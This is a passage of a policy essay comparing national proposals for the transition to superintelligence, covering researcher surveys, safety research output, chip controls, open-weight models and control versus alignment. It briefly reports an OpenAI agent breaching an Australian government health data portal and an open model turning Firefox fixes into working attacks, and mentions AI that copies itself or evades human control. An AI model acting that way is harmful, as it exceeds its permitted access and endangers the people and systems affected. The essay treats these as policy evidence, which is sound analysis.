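The size of that gap is less reliable than its direction. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Asian respondents' answer to this version was 104 years instead of 30, and that 74-year difference is much larger than the 44-year gap between the two continents. They also expected automating the job of AI researcher to take 109 years, which is inconsistent with automating every occupation in 104. European respondents expected it to take 80 years, so the Asian group did not give the earliest forecast for the job that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

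The gap was smaller seven years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15 per cent of those reached. Of these, 1,714 answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, and those educated in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The comparison group had changed, so the fall from 44 years to 11 overstates how much opinions converged.

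Researchers educated in Asia gave a higher median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, 10 per cent against 5 per cent for those from North America and Europe. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome was also higher, 15 per cent against 10 per cent for the North Americans.

AI Impacts, a survey group in Berkeley, California, repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the organisers invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. The forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2047 to 2042. The median chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, the figure the Asian group had given a year earlier. AI Impacts'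 own notice of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, does not divide them by region, so the 2023 regional split may be the newest available.

These surveys have two weaknesses as evidence about plans. They define region by where someone studied as an undergraduate, and many of the Asian respondents now work elsewhere. A Tsinghua graduate working in California counts as Asian in the survey, but a plan by that person would count as Anglophone under the definition used here. The main question is also about machines that outperform people by any margin, so someone could expect human-level machines early and superintelligence much later. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of machines outperforming them, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years.

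There is little evidence on that second step. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion but call their regional findings speculative. They interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, and none of the five companies they counted as frontier developers was Chinese. They found a clearer divide by employer, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. If this holds elsewhere, countries without such laboratories would have fewer people who expect superintelligence soon, regardless of culture.

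This explanation fits officials better. In *Does China care about AGI?*, a February 2026 newsletter, Kyle Chan observes that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers seem much less focused on a race to build it. A forum discussion, *Comprehensive up-to-date resources*, likewise finds no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers expect AGI soon, and says the government treats AI as one of many important technologies. This is consistent with the AI Plus programme and its adoption targets. The explanation does not account for Eddie Wu, who expects superintelligence but included no safety checks when he described the path to it.

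Public opinion may also matter, since hopeful voters and consumers put less pressure on anyone to plan for a catastrophe. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index shows that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. But respondents may have been thinking of everyday tools such as translation apps rather than superintelligence. *China's Last Bus* also warns that what looks like enthusiasm to foreigners may be fear, because many Chinese people remember losing their jobs in the 1990s or seeing others lose theirs.

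### Proposals about power

A complete plan has to specify who will control superintelligence, and in some countries that is a risky subject for a scholar. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and others, describes a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* finds that mainstream Chinese outlets covered the scenario but left out the race. A cautious writer, an editor, a publisher or a higher official may have removed it, and the analysis warns against reading too much into one case.

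Fear of the subject does not seem to be the main cause, because Chinese proposals are not weakest on who decides. Ten of the 11 Chinese proposals in the table address that element at least in part, compared with seven of the eight others. Wang's foreign monitors and Di's prediction of payouts to the groups that most alarm the rulers are also not timid ideas.

Fear may still influence what Chinese authors choose to discuss. Most write about authority between countries, or between people and machines. Apart from Wang, they say little about who inside China should be able to overrule the owner of a superintelligence. That would be the most sensitive part of a Chinese plan, and an author could leave it out without being asked to.

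Research on the dangers themselves seems to be easier. *Survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that two people at Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at their own university about frontier AI risks in April 2024. They note that public survey data on AI is relatively rare in China, but they were able to collect and publish theirs.

Political caution could account for the gaps in China and Russia. But writers in Paris, Delhi and Tokyo can criticise their governments openly, and they have not produced complete plans either, so something else must explain the gaps there. Comparing what Chinese scholars write at home with what they write after moving abroad would show how much caution matters.

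### Money and institutions

Writing a long plan takes time, and someone usually has to pay for it. MIRI, the AI Futures Project and ControlAI all employ people to think about superintelligence. This work is clustered even within the United States. MIRI, AI Impacts and the training programme through which Field and colleagues did their interviews are all in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the 2023 survey, is across the bay in San Francisco.

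AI safety research in general is much less concentrated. According to ETO, the United States produced the most English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, with 11,829, followed by China with 6,772, Germany with 2,588, Britain with 2,471 and India with 2,327. Among organisations, Carnegie Mellon ranked first, followed by Tsinghua University, with 588 articles, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Over the period, the American total grew by 66 per cent, China's by 365 per cent and India's, from a low base, by 1,481 per cent.

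The shortage must have a narrower cause than a lack of research capacity. If the number of plans were proportional to the amount of research, China would have more than half as many plans as the United States, and Germany would have slightly more than Britain. Most safety papers address a particular fault or method, and a university can reward hundreds of them without employing anyone to describe how the whole transition should go.

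The counts are also rough. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition of safety and sometimes makes mistakes, and the counts exclude papers published only in Chinese. ETO's earlier figures imply about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023 (30 per cent of 45,000), which is more than its current total for 2019 to 2024, even though the field was growing. The lower total is more likely due to a change in the data or the method than to a collapse in American research.

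Even so, ETO finds that authors at Chinese organisations are less prominent in safety than in AI research overall. Older Georgetown figures, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, show a starker difference. From 2017 to 2021, safety made up 5 per cent of American AI papers and 1 per cent of Chinese ones. China's rapid growth since then has probably narrowed that difference.

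Funding figures would be a better test, but there is no good country-by-country total for this kind of writing, and one foundation's grant doesn't show what a researcher in Delhi or Tokyo can raise. Governments outside the United States and Britain can find large sums for AI, as EFAI shows, but they spend them on laboratories, processors and skills. Ten writers for a year would cost a tiny fraction of EFAI's budget, so the obstacle is partly that nobody with money has wanted a transition plan.

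Wang worked independently, so money is not strictly necessary to produce a plan. But he had no institution to find him reviewers or promote his plan to officials, while Plan A had a team, several named endorsements and coverage in Axios. Concentrated money may therefore affect which plans people hear about as much as which ones get written, and that would bias the table in the same direction as searching in English.

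### Separating the explanations

The evidence best supports a combination of two causes. Few organisations outside the United States and Britain pay anyone to write about the whole transition, and the governments that could change this do not seem to expect superintelligence soon. The surveys are evidence against the broader claim that researchers elsewhere expect advanced AI later. Sector-by-sector planning explains the form of China's documents better than it explains what they leave out, and political caution cannot explain the scarcity of complete plans in Europe or India.

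Some of the explanations predict the same observations. If a Chinese institute had written a full plan and kept it internal, or if its staff had decided that the subject was too sensitive to write about at all, outsiders would see no plan. It is just as hard to separate the effects of expectations and institutions, because people who think superintelligence is close found organisations to prepare for it, and those organisations then attract others who think the same, some of them from Asia. A survey that recorded where researchers work now as well as where they studied could show how much of this is due to migration. If researchers working in Beijing or Bangalore still expected advanced AI as early as the 2023 figures suggest, low expectations could not explain why they don't write plans.

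## Which shared assumptions would change if all traditions counted equally

The six shared assumptions might seem more widely held than they are because the same few English-speaking groups keep publishing them. Giving every tradition equal weight could correct this, but the result depends on what counts as a tradition.

### What equal weight could mean

The simplest rule gives each document one vote. This favours whoever publishes most, so the Chinese government would get several votes. Another rule gives each author one vote and counts a government or organisation as a single author. A third gives each tradition one vote, so Japan would count as much as China.

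The first assumption shows how much the choice matters. It combines the claim that plans should centre on superintelligence with the claim that superintelligence will arrive within years. Few of the 24 proposals compared earlier give a date, so the count below covers only the first claim. A proposal counts as accepting that claim if it is built around AI far more capable than people, as rejecting it if its author argues against planning around such AI, and as silent otherwise.

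All five English-language plans accept this assumption, as do Wu's speech, Zeng's co-alignment paper, the Fudan report, the Red Lines call and the plans by Wang, Turchin and Yamakawa. Only Di rejects it. The other 11 proposals, including every government programme, do not address it.

| Rule | Accept | Reject | Silent | Acceptance, all votes | Acceptance, without the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
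| One vote per document | 12 | 1 | 11 | 50% | 92% |
| One vote per author | 12 | 1 | 8 | 57% | 92% |
| One vote per tradition | 3 | 0 | 4 | 43% | 100% |

The author count combines the Chinese government's three entries into one, and the two projects that Zeng led into another. In the last row, each tradition counts once, for the position that most of its proposals take. That row excludes the BRICS statement because it belongs to several traditions.

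Changing the rule moves acceptance by at most 14 points, but leaving out the silent proposals raises it by at least 35. Silence doesn't imply dissent, since an African Union official who writes about crop yields and language data has neither denied that superintelligence is coming nor agreed to plan for it.

Voting by tradition also gives odd results. Yamakawa alone decides Japan's vote, while Di, the only dissenter, is outvoted by Chinese proposals that are silent on the assumption. The Shanghai AI Laboratory counts as silent because its roadmap leads to AGI, but its researchers think AI may soon surpass human intelligence. If they counted as accepting the assumption, the Chinese proposals would be tied.

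When superintelligence will arrive is a question of fact, so a vote can't settle it, and all seven traditions could be wrong. Consulting more traditions helps only if they bring new evidence or better arguments. Who should benefit first is a question of value, and people deserve a say in it because they will live with the answer. Most of the six assumptions mix the two kinds of question. A sensible way to count traditions equally would be to consider all their arguments with the same care, settle questions of fact by evidence, and settle questions of value by vote.

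### Superintelligence within years

Di thinks AI may keep approaching superintelligence without reaching it. If he is right, a plan that assumes an early arrival would waste money and attention, and officials who had prepared for a crisis that never came might ignore the next warning. Preparing too late is harder to repair, since a government may have no chance to try again.

Recent measurements show fast growth in particular skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that scores on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute says that in April 2026 two new models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had seen since it began testing. These results are evidence against the view that progress has already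 stalled. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because fast progress can still level off before reaching it.

Chinese officials' silence about AGI doesn't necessarily mean they think it is impossible. OODA Loop's *China has a different vision for AI* describes Xi as having little to say about AGI while he pushed companies towards practical applications. But The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* reports that in April 2025 the Shanghai government offered funding for research towards AGI with new kinds of models, which it would be unlikely to do if its officials thought AGI was impossible. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University said at an event described by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that the American emphasis on models and the Chinese emphasis on applications could converge over time.

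Even so, Chinese believers in superintelligence have seen themselves as outnumbered. In *ASI*, a report subtitled "Minority Report", Yang Qingfeng's group conceded that few scholars treated superintelligence as a real and approaching problem, but argued that events were proving those few right (Yang, 2025).

The assumption about when superintelligence will arrive needs to be restated as a requirement that a plan work if it arrives within years and still be worth having if it does not. Karnofsky's if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to measured capabilities, meet this requirement, but a fixed calendar such as Plan A's does not.

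### American leadership

Beijing objects to American leadership more openly than to any of the other assumptions. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but said the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A good argument for this is that American AI can harm countries with no influence over American companies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia, which has no place in a channel between Washington and Beijing, said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

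The opposing argument is that only those with the strongest models can slow their development, and that a UN agreement could take years. Zeng Yi partly agrees, since he holds the countries with the most advanced AI most responsible.

Estimates of the United States' lead over China in AI vary by source. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index by Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*).

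The last figure makes the two countries look closer than they are. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. If those are percentages, DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's model 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 per cent larger. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models in general. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two.

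A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one country is six months ahead. Under METR's older estimate, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, so the leader's agents can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's. Under METR's later figure of 89 days, they can handle tasks about four times as long.

The assumption should be that whichever country has the strongest models acts first. The United States is probably still ahead, so it makes sense for it to act early, but the same duty would pass to China if Chinese laboratories took the lead. Being ahead does not entitle a country to write the rules for everyone else, because those rules depend on values that the other traditions have good reason to contest.

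Beijing need not wait for Washington. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that work on the dialogue had begun.

### Chips as time and leverage

Xi and the BRICS leaders want wider access to technology, and Di expects American sanctions to leave China with a chip industry of its own. Supporters of the sanctions can accept Di's forecast and still defend them, because a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2030 would come too late if the next two or three years are decisive.

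The newest evidence comes from November's US rule on overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says that Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but might delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

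If that interval doubled for good, Moonshot's next model would arrive six months late and the one after it a year late. The delay from the controls would then grow with each generation. But the rule is only one cause of the delays. American companies had also become better at blocking distillation, which had held up GLM-5.5 before the rule existed. Moonshot had reportedly begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the controls and the crackdown on distillation could together cause a lag of up to nine months.

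The delays may not last. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites Triolo's view that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term, but expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

Chinese developers are also finding ways to use less hardware. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the planned size of GLM-5.5, needs about 3 terabytes of memory at 8 bits per number and half that at 4 bits. Moonshot has applied the method to training as well as to finished models. Zhipu claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size,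 though the company has an obvious interest in making that claim.

A different technical route could weaken the controls further. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state laboratory for general AI in Beijing, said in 2025 that China would "always remain followers" if it copied the American reliance on computing power, according to The Economist. Plan A and the MIRI draft assume that counting chips will reveal dangerous projects. If someone found a way to train a very capable system with little computation, inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss the project.

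The claim that chip limits provide time holds for now, and probably will through at least 2027. The claim that they provide leverage has much less support, because Beijing has not accepted any limit on its AI in exchange for chips. In an article from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a scholar surnamed Cai warns that more American pressure could turn China's effort to catch up into a contest built around open-source models. Washington would then find it harder to restrict its rival, because the models would already be widely available.

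The present rule is also far from what an agreement would need. It applies to overseas computing arrangements above roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 47 times the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, and it restricts only one side. Chip limits on both powers would answer much of the Chinese objection, though countries such as Malaysia and Thailand would still want a say. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to those countries, though neither is a party to the dispute.

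### A few holders of the strongest models

Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek fears a world in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and Barrot fears a foreign kill switch. Open models reduce both dangers and also cost less. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that a group of Chinese models released around Lunar New Year performed within a few per cent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price.

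That price may not last, because investors are paying for part of it. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. A country that relies on cheap Chinese models could find them more expensive, or closed, once the weaker developers have failed.

Nobody can recall a released model, and this argument for restricting open models has grown stronger as they have improved. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, which a small criminal group could afford.

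Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open systems can stop millions of attacks. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. This is persuasive for hospitals but less so for software companies, which can use AI to repair their own code.

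Restriction can work only while open models lag behind closed ones, and the lag is short. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and in a later analysis at four months for models released since January 2026. On cyber tasks, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months and AISI found four to seven, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The tests differ too much to show a clear trend, but none suggests that the leaders can keep a capability to themselves for even a year.

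For today's models, then, the assumption barely holds. A few companies have the best systems to themselves for some months, and defenders can use that time to repair software, but afterwards anyone may download something similar. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open ones.

The assumption is easier to defend for a system that could cause a catastrophe by itself, since a delay of months would not be enough. Such a model's weights should stay in few hands, but the people who hold them need not be the only ones who decide how to use them. A council of many governments could have authority over a monitored data centre. The English-language plans tend to treat custody of the weights and authority over their use as a single question, while the African Union and BRICS texts are mostly about authority.

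### Safety as control or alignment

Most traditions agree that people should keep control of AI. In the 2025 Shanghai Consensus, Chinese and Western scientists called on governments and researchers to keep AI under human control and aligned with human values. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the statement and reports on Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who wants Shanghai to become a centre for this work.

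The agreement is weaker in detail. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals and sorted 430 passages by risk or governance method. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed the cases where their judgements differed.

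They found strong overlap on four subjects: unreliable systems, users who know too little about the AI they are dealing with, consultation between government, industry and experts, and the use of AI to improve safety. The last covers uses such as spotting suspicious internet traffic, which are much simpler than the alignment work Plan A would give to AIs.

Overlap on dangerous capabilities was only moderate. In American documents, the question was how much an AI would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, compared with what that person could find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model with a filter that blocks forbidden words might pass the Chinese test and still help a skilled chemist who avoided those words.

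Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but American documents discussed it far more. Documents from the two countries overlapped weakly on privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as computing power. The weak overlap on input controls is another problem for plans that begin by controlling chips.

The comparison quickly became dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from federal agencies and the White House, many of them from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese safety framework that added loss of control came after the comparison, as did the Shanghai laboratory's tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an observation that the laboratory's methods have moved closer to American and British ones, even though Chinese and American regulations have not converged. Siddiqui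 and colleagues also excluded international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

Individual writers disagree more fundamentally. Zeng and Yamakawa doubt that people can control a superintelligence forever, and Yang Qingfeng's group sees the danger in what a relationship with AI does to a person. If control fails, their work on coexistence becomes more useful than another containment method. But control is easier to reverse than coexistence, because a government can later loosen limits that are too tight but may be unable to take back a vote it has given an AI.

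The assumption still holds as a minimum until someone shows that alignment works. But it is incomplete, because an AI that perfectly obeyed a censor or a company's largest shareholder would satisfy it. Laboratories in Shanghai and California cannot decide for people in Lagos or Lima whose goals the AI should serve, because that is not a factual question, as whether a method of control works is.

### Benefits after the transition

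There are reasons to put distribution last, as the English-language plans do. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to receive a share of the wealth, and a dispute over shares could delay an agreement on safety. It is also unclear how much wealth there will be to divide.

Nearly all the Chinese, Indian and African texts begin with access to AI, but they contain little on who would share the wealth from a superintelligence. Yao Xu of Fudan University identifies 15 propositions in the chair's statement from the 2026 Shanghai conference. His account, summarised in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), gives inclusive development its own heading, separate from the balance between development and security.

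The reason to begin early is that countries can bargain with data, data centre sites, inspections or a vote before the transition. Afterwards, the owners of a superintelligence might need none of these, and whether they kept a promise to share would depend on their generosity. African countries that already pay far more for processors relative to their incomes have little reason to expect the gains to reach them without an agreement.

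If all traditions counted equally, plans could no longer assume that the division of superintelligence's benefits can be settled later. Governments can leave the amounts open, but they should settle who has a claim and who will enforce it before anyone builds a superintelligence. Plan A already does part of this for Americans and promises other countries a share. That promise would be stronger if those countries had helped write it.

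Representation matters most here, since more than six billion people live outside China and the United States, but one vote per tradition would be a poor way to provide it. India would have the same weight as Japan despite having more than ten times as many people, and Latin America would have no vote because the search found no separate proposal from there.

### Whose interests the texts serve

One objection to giving all traditions equal weight is that official texts serve state interests. China is short of advanced chips, so it calls for lower technology barriers. The European Commission wants European data centres, and India wants the freedom to regulate lightly. A reader could reasonably discount what each of them says about the dangers of restriction.

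American texts deserve the same discount. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race served the technology companies that had promoted it for years. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* that year, and competitiveness is one of its three pillars. Amodei's company would benefit from the chip controls he recommends.

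Measurements can also serve the interests of those who make them. DeepSeek described its V4 model as roughly level with the current American models, while CAISI placed it well behind, and each account suited the side that gave it. The Decoder thinks CAISI probably has a political agenda.

Readers should demand more evidence for claims that serve the speaker's interest and less for claims that go against it, though having an interest doesn't make a claim false. For instance, Cai acknowledges that Chinese models still trail the best American ones, and Amodei wants to slow down an industry he profits from.

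### Borrowed ideas

Agreement between traditions also counts for less when their writers draw on the same work. At least six of the seven non-Anglophone proposals that accept superintelligence as the centre of a plan have visible links to English-language work. Wang and Yamakawa start from Bostrom, and Turchin wrote with two Americans. Zeng signed both of the 2023 open letters, according to MIRI. Kokotajlo and Hendrycks signed the Red Lines call. In the Chinese text published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan report cites the letter calling for a pause, the 2025 statement on superintelligence and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

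These 12 proposals probably provide much less independent support than their number suggests. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. Twelve forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The proposals are not simple forecasts, and nobody has measured the correlation among them, so this calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be.

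The English-language plans also borrow from one another, since their writers know and answer each other. Readers of the same source can still reach different conclusions. The Fudan writers cite the English-language literature to criticise its premises, and Zeng signed the letters but imagines a future in which people and AIs revise their values together. Partial disagreement from someone who has read the standard argument is more informative than another endorsement.

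### Rewarding vagueness

Equal weight could also favour texts that commit their authors to very little, such as the New Delhi declaration. If every call for human control counts as support for the fifth assumption, a government can join the majority without changing what it does. Siddiqui and colleagues had this problem with both countries' promises to work with international partners on AI, which were so broad that the researchers could not tell whether the two governments agreed.

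Vagueness occurs in more than one tradition. The MIRI draft sets exact limits for training runs but no exact test for ending the halt, and Amodei's speed limit has no agreed unit. Chinese domestic rules can be quite specific. Du's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compared American, European and Chinese policy documents and found that binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of the regulatory approaches in the Chinese ones. That figure shows how much the documents emphasise legislation, but little about how strict the laws are.

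A fairer count would give weight only to claims that rule something out. Xue Lan's demand that AI not improve itself without human engineers would count, because it would forbid what Eddie Wu wants to build. Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control would not count until he named a system that China would refuse to build. By the same standard, Plan A's promise to share wealth with other countries would not count until it included an amount or a rule for calculating one.
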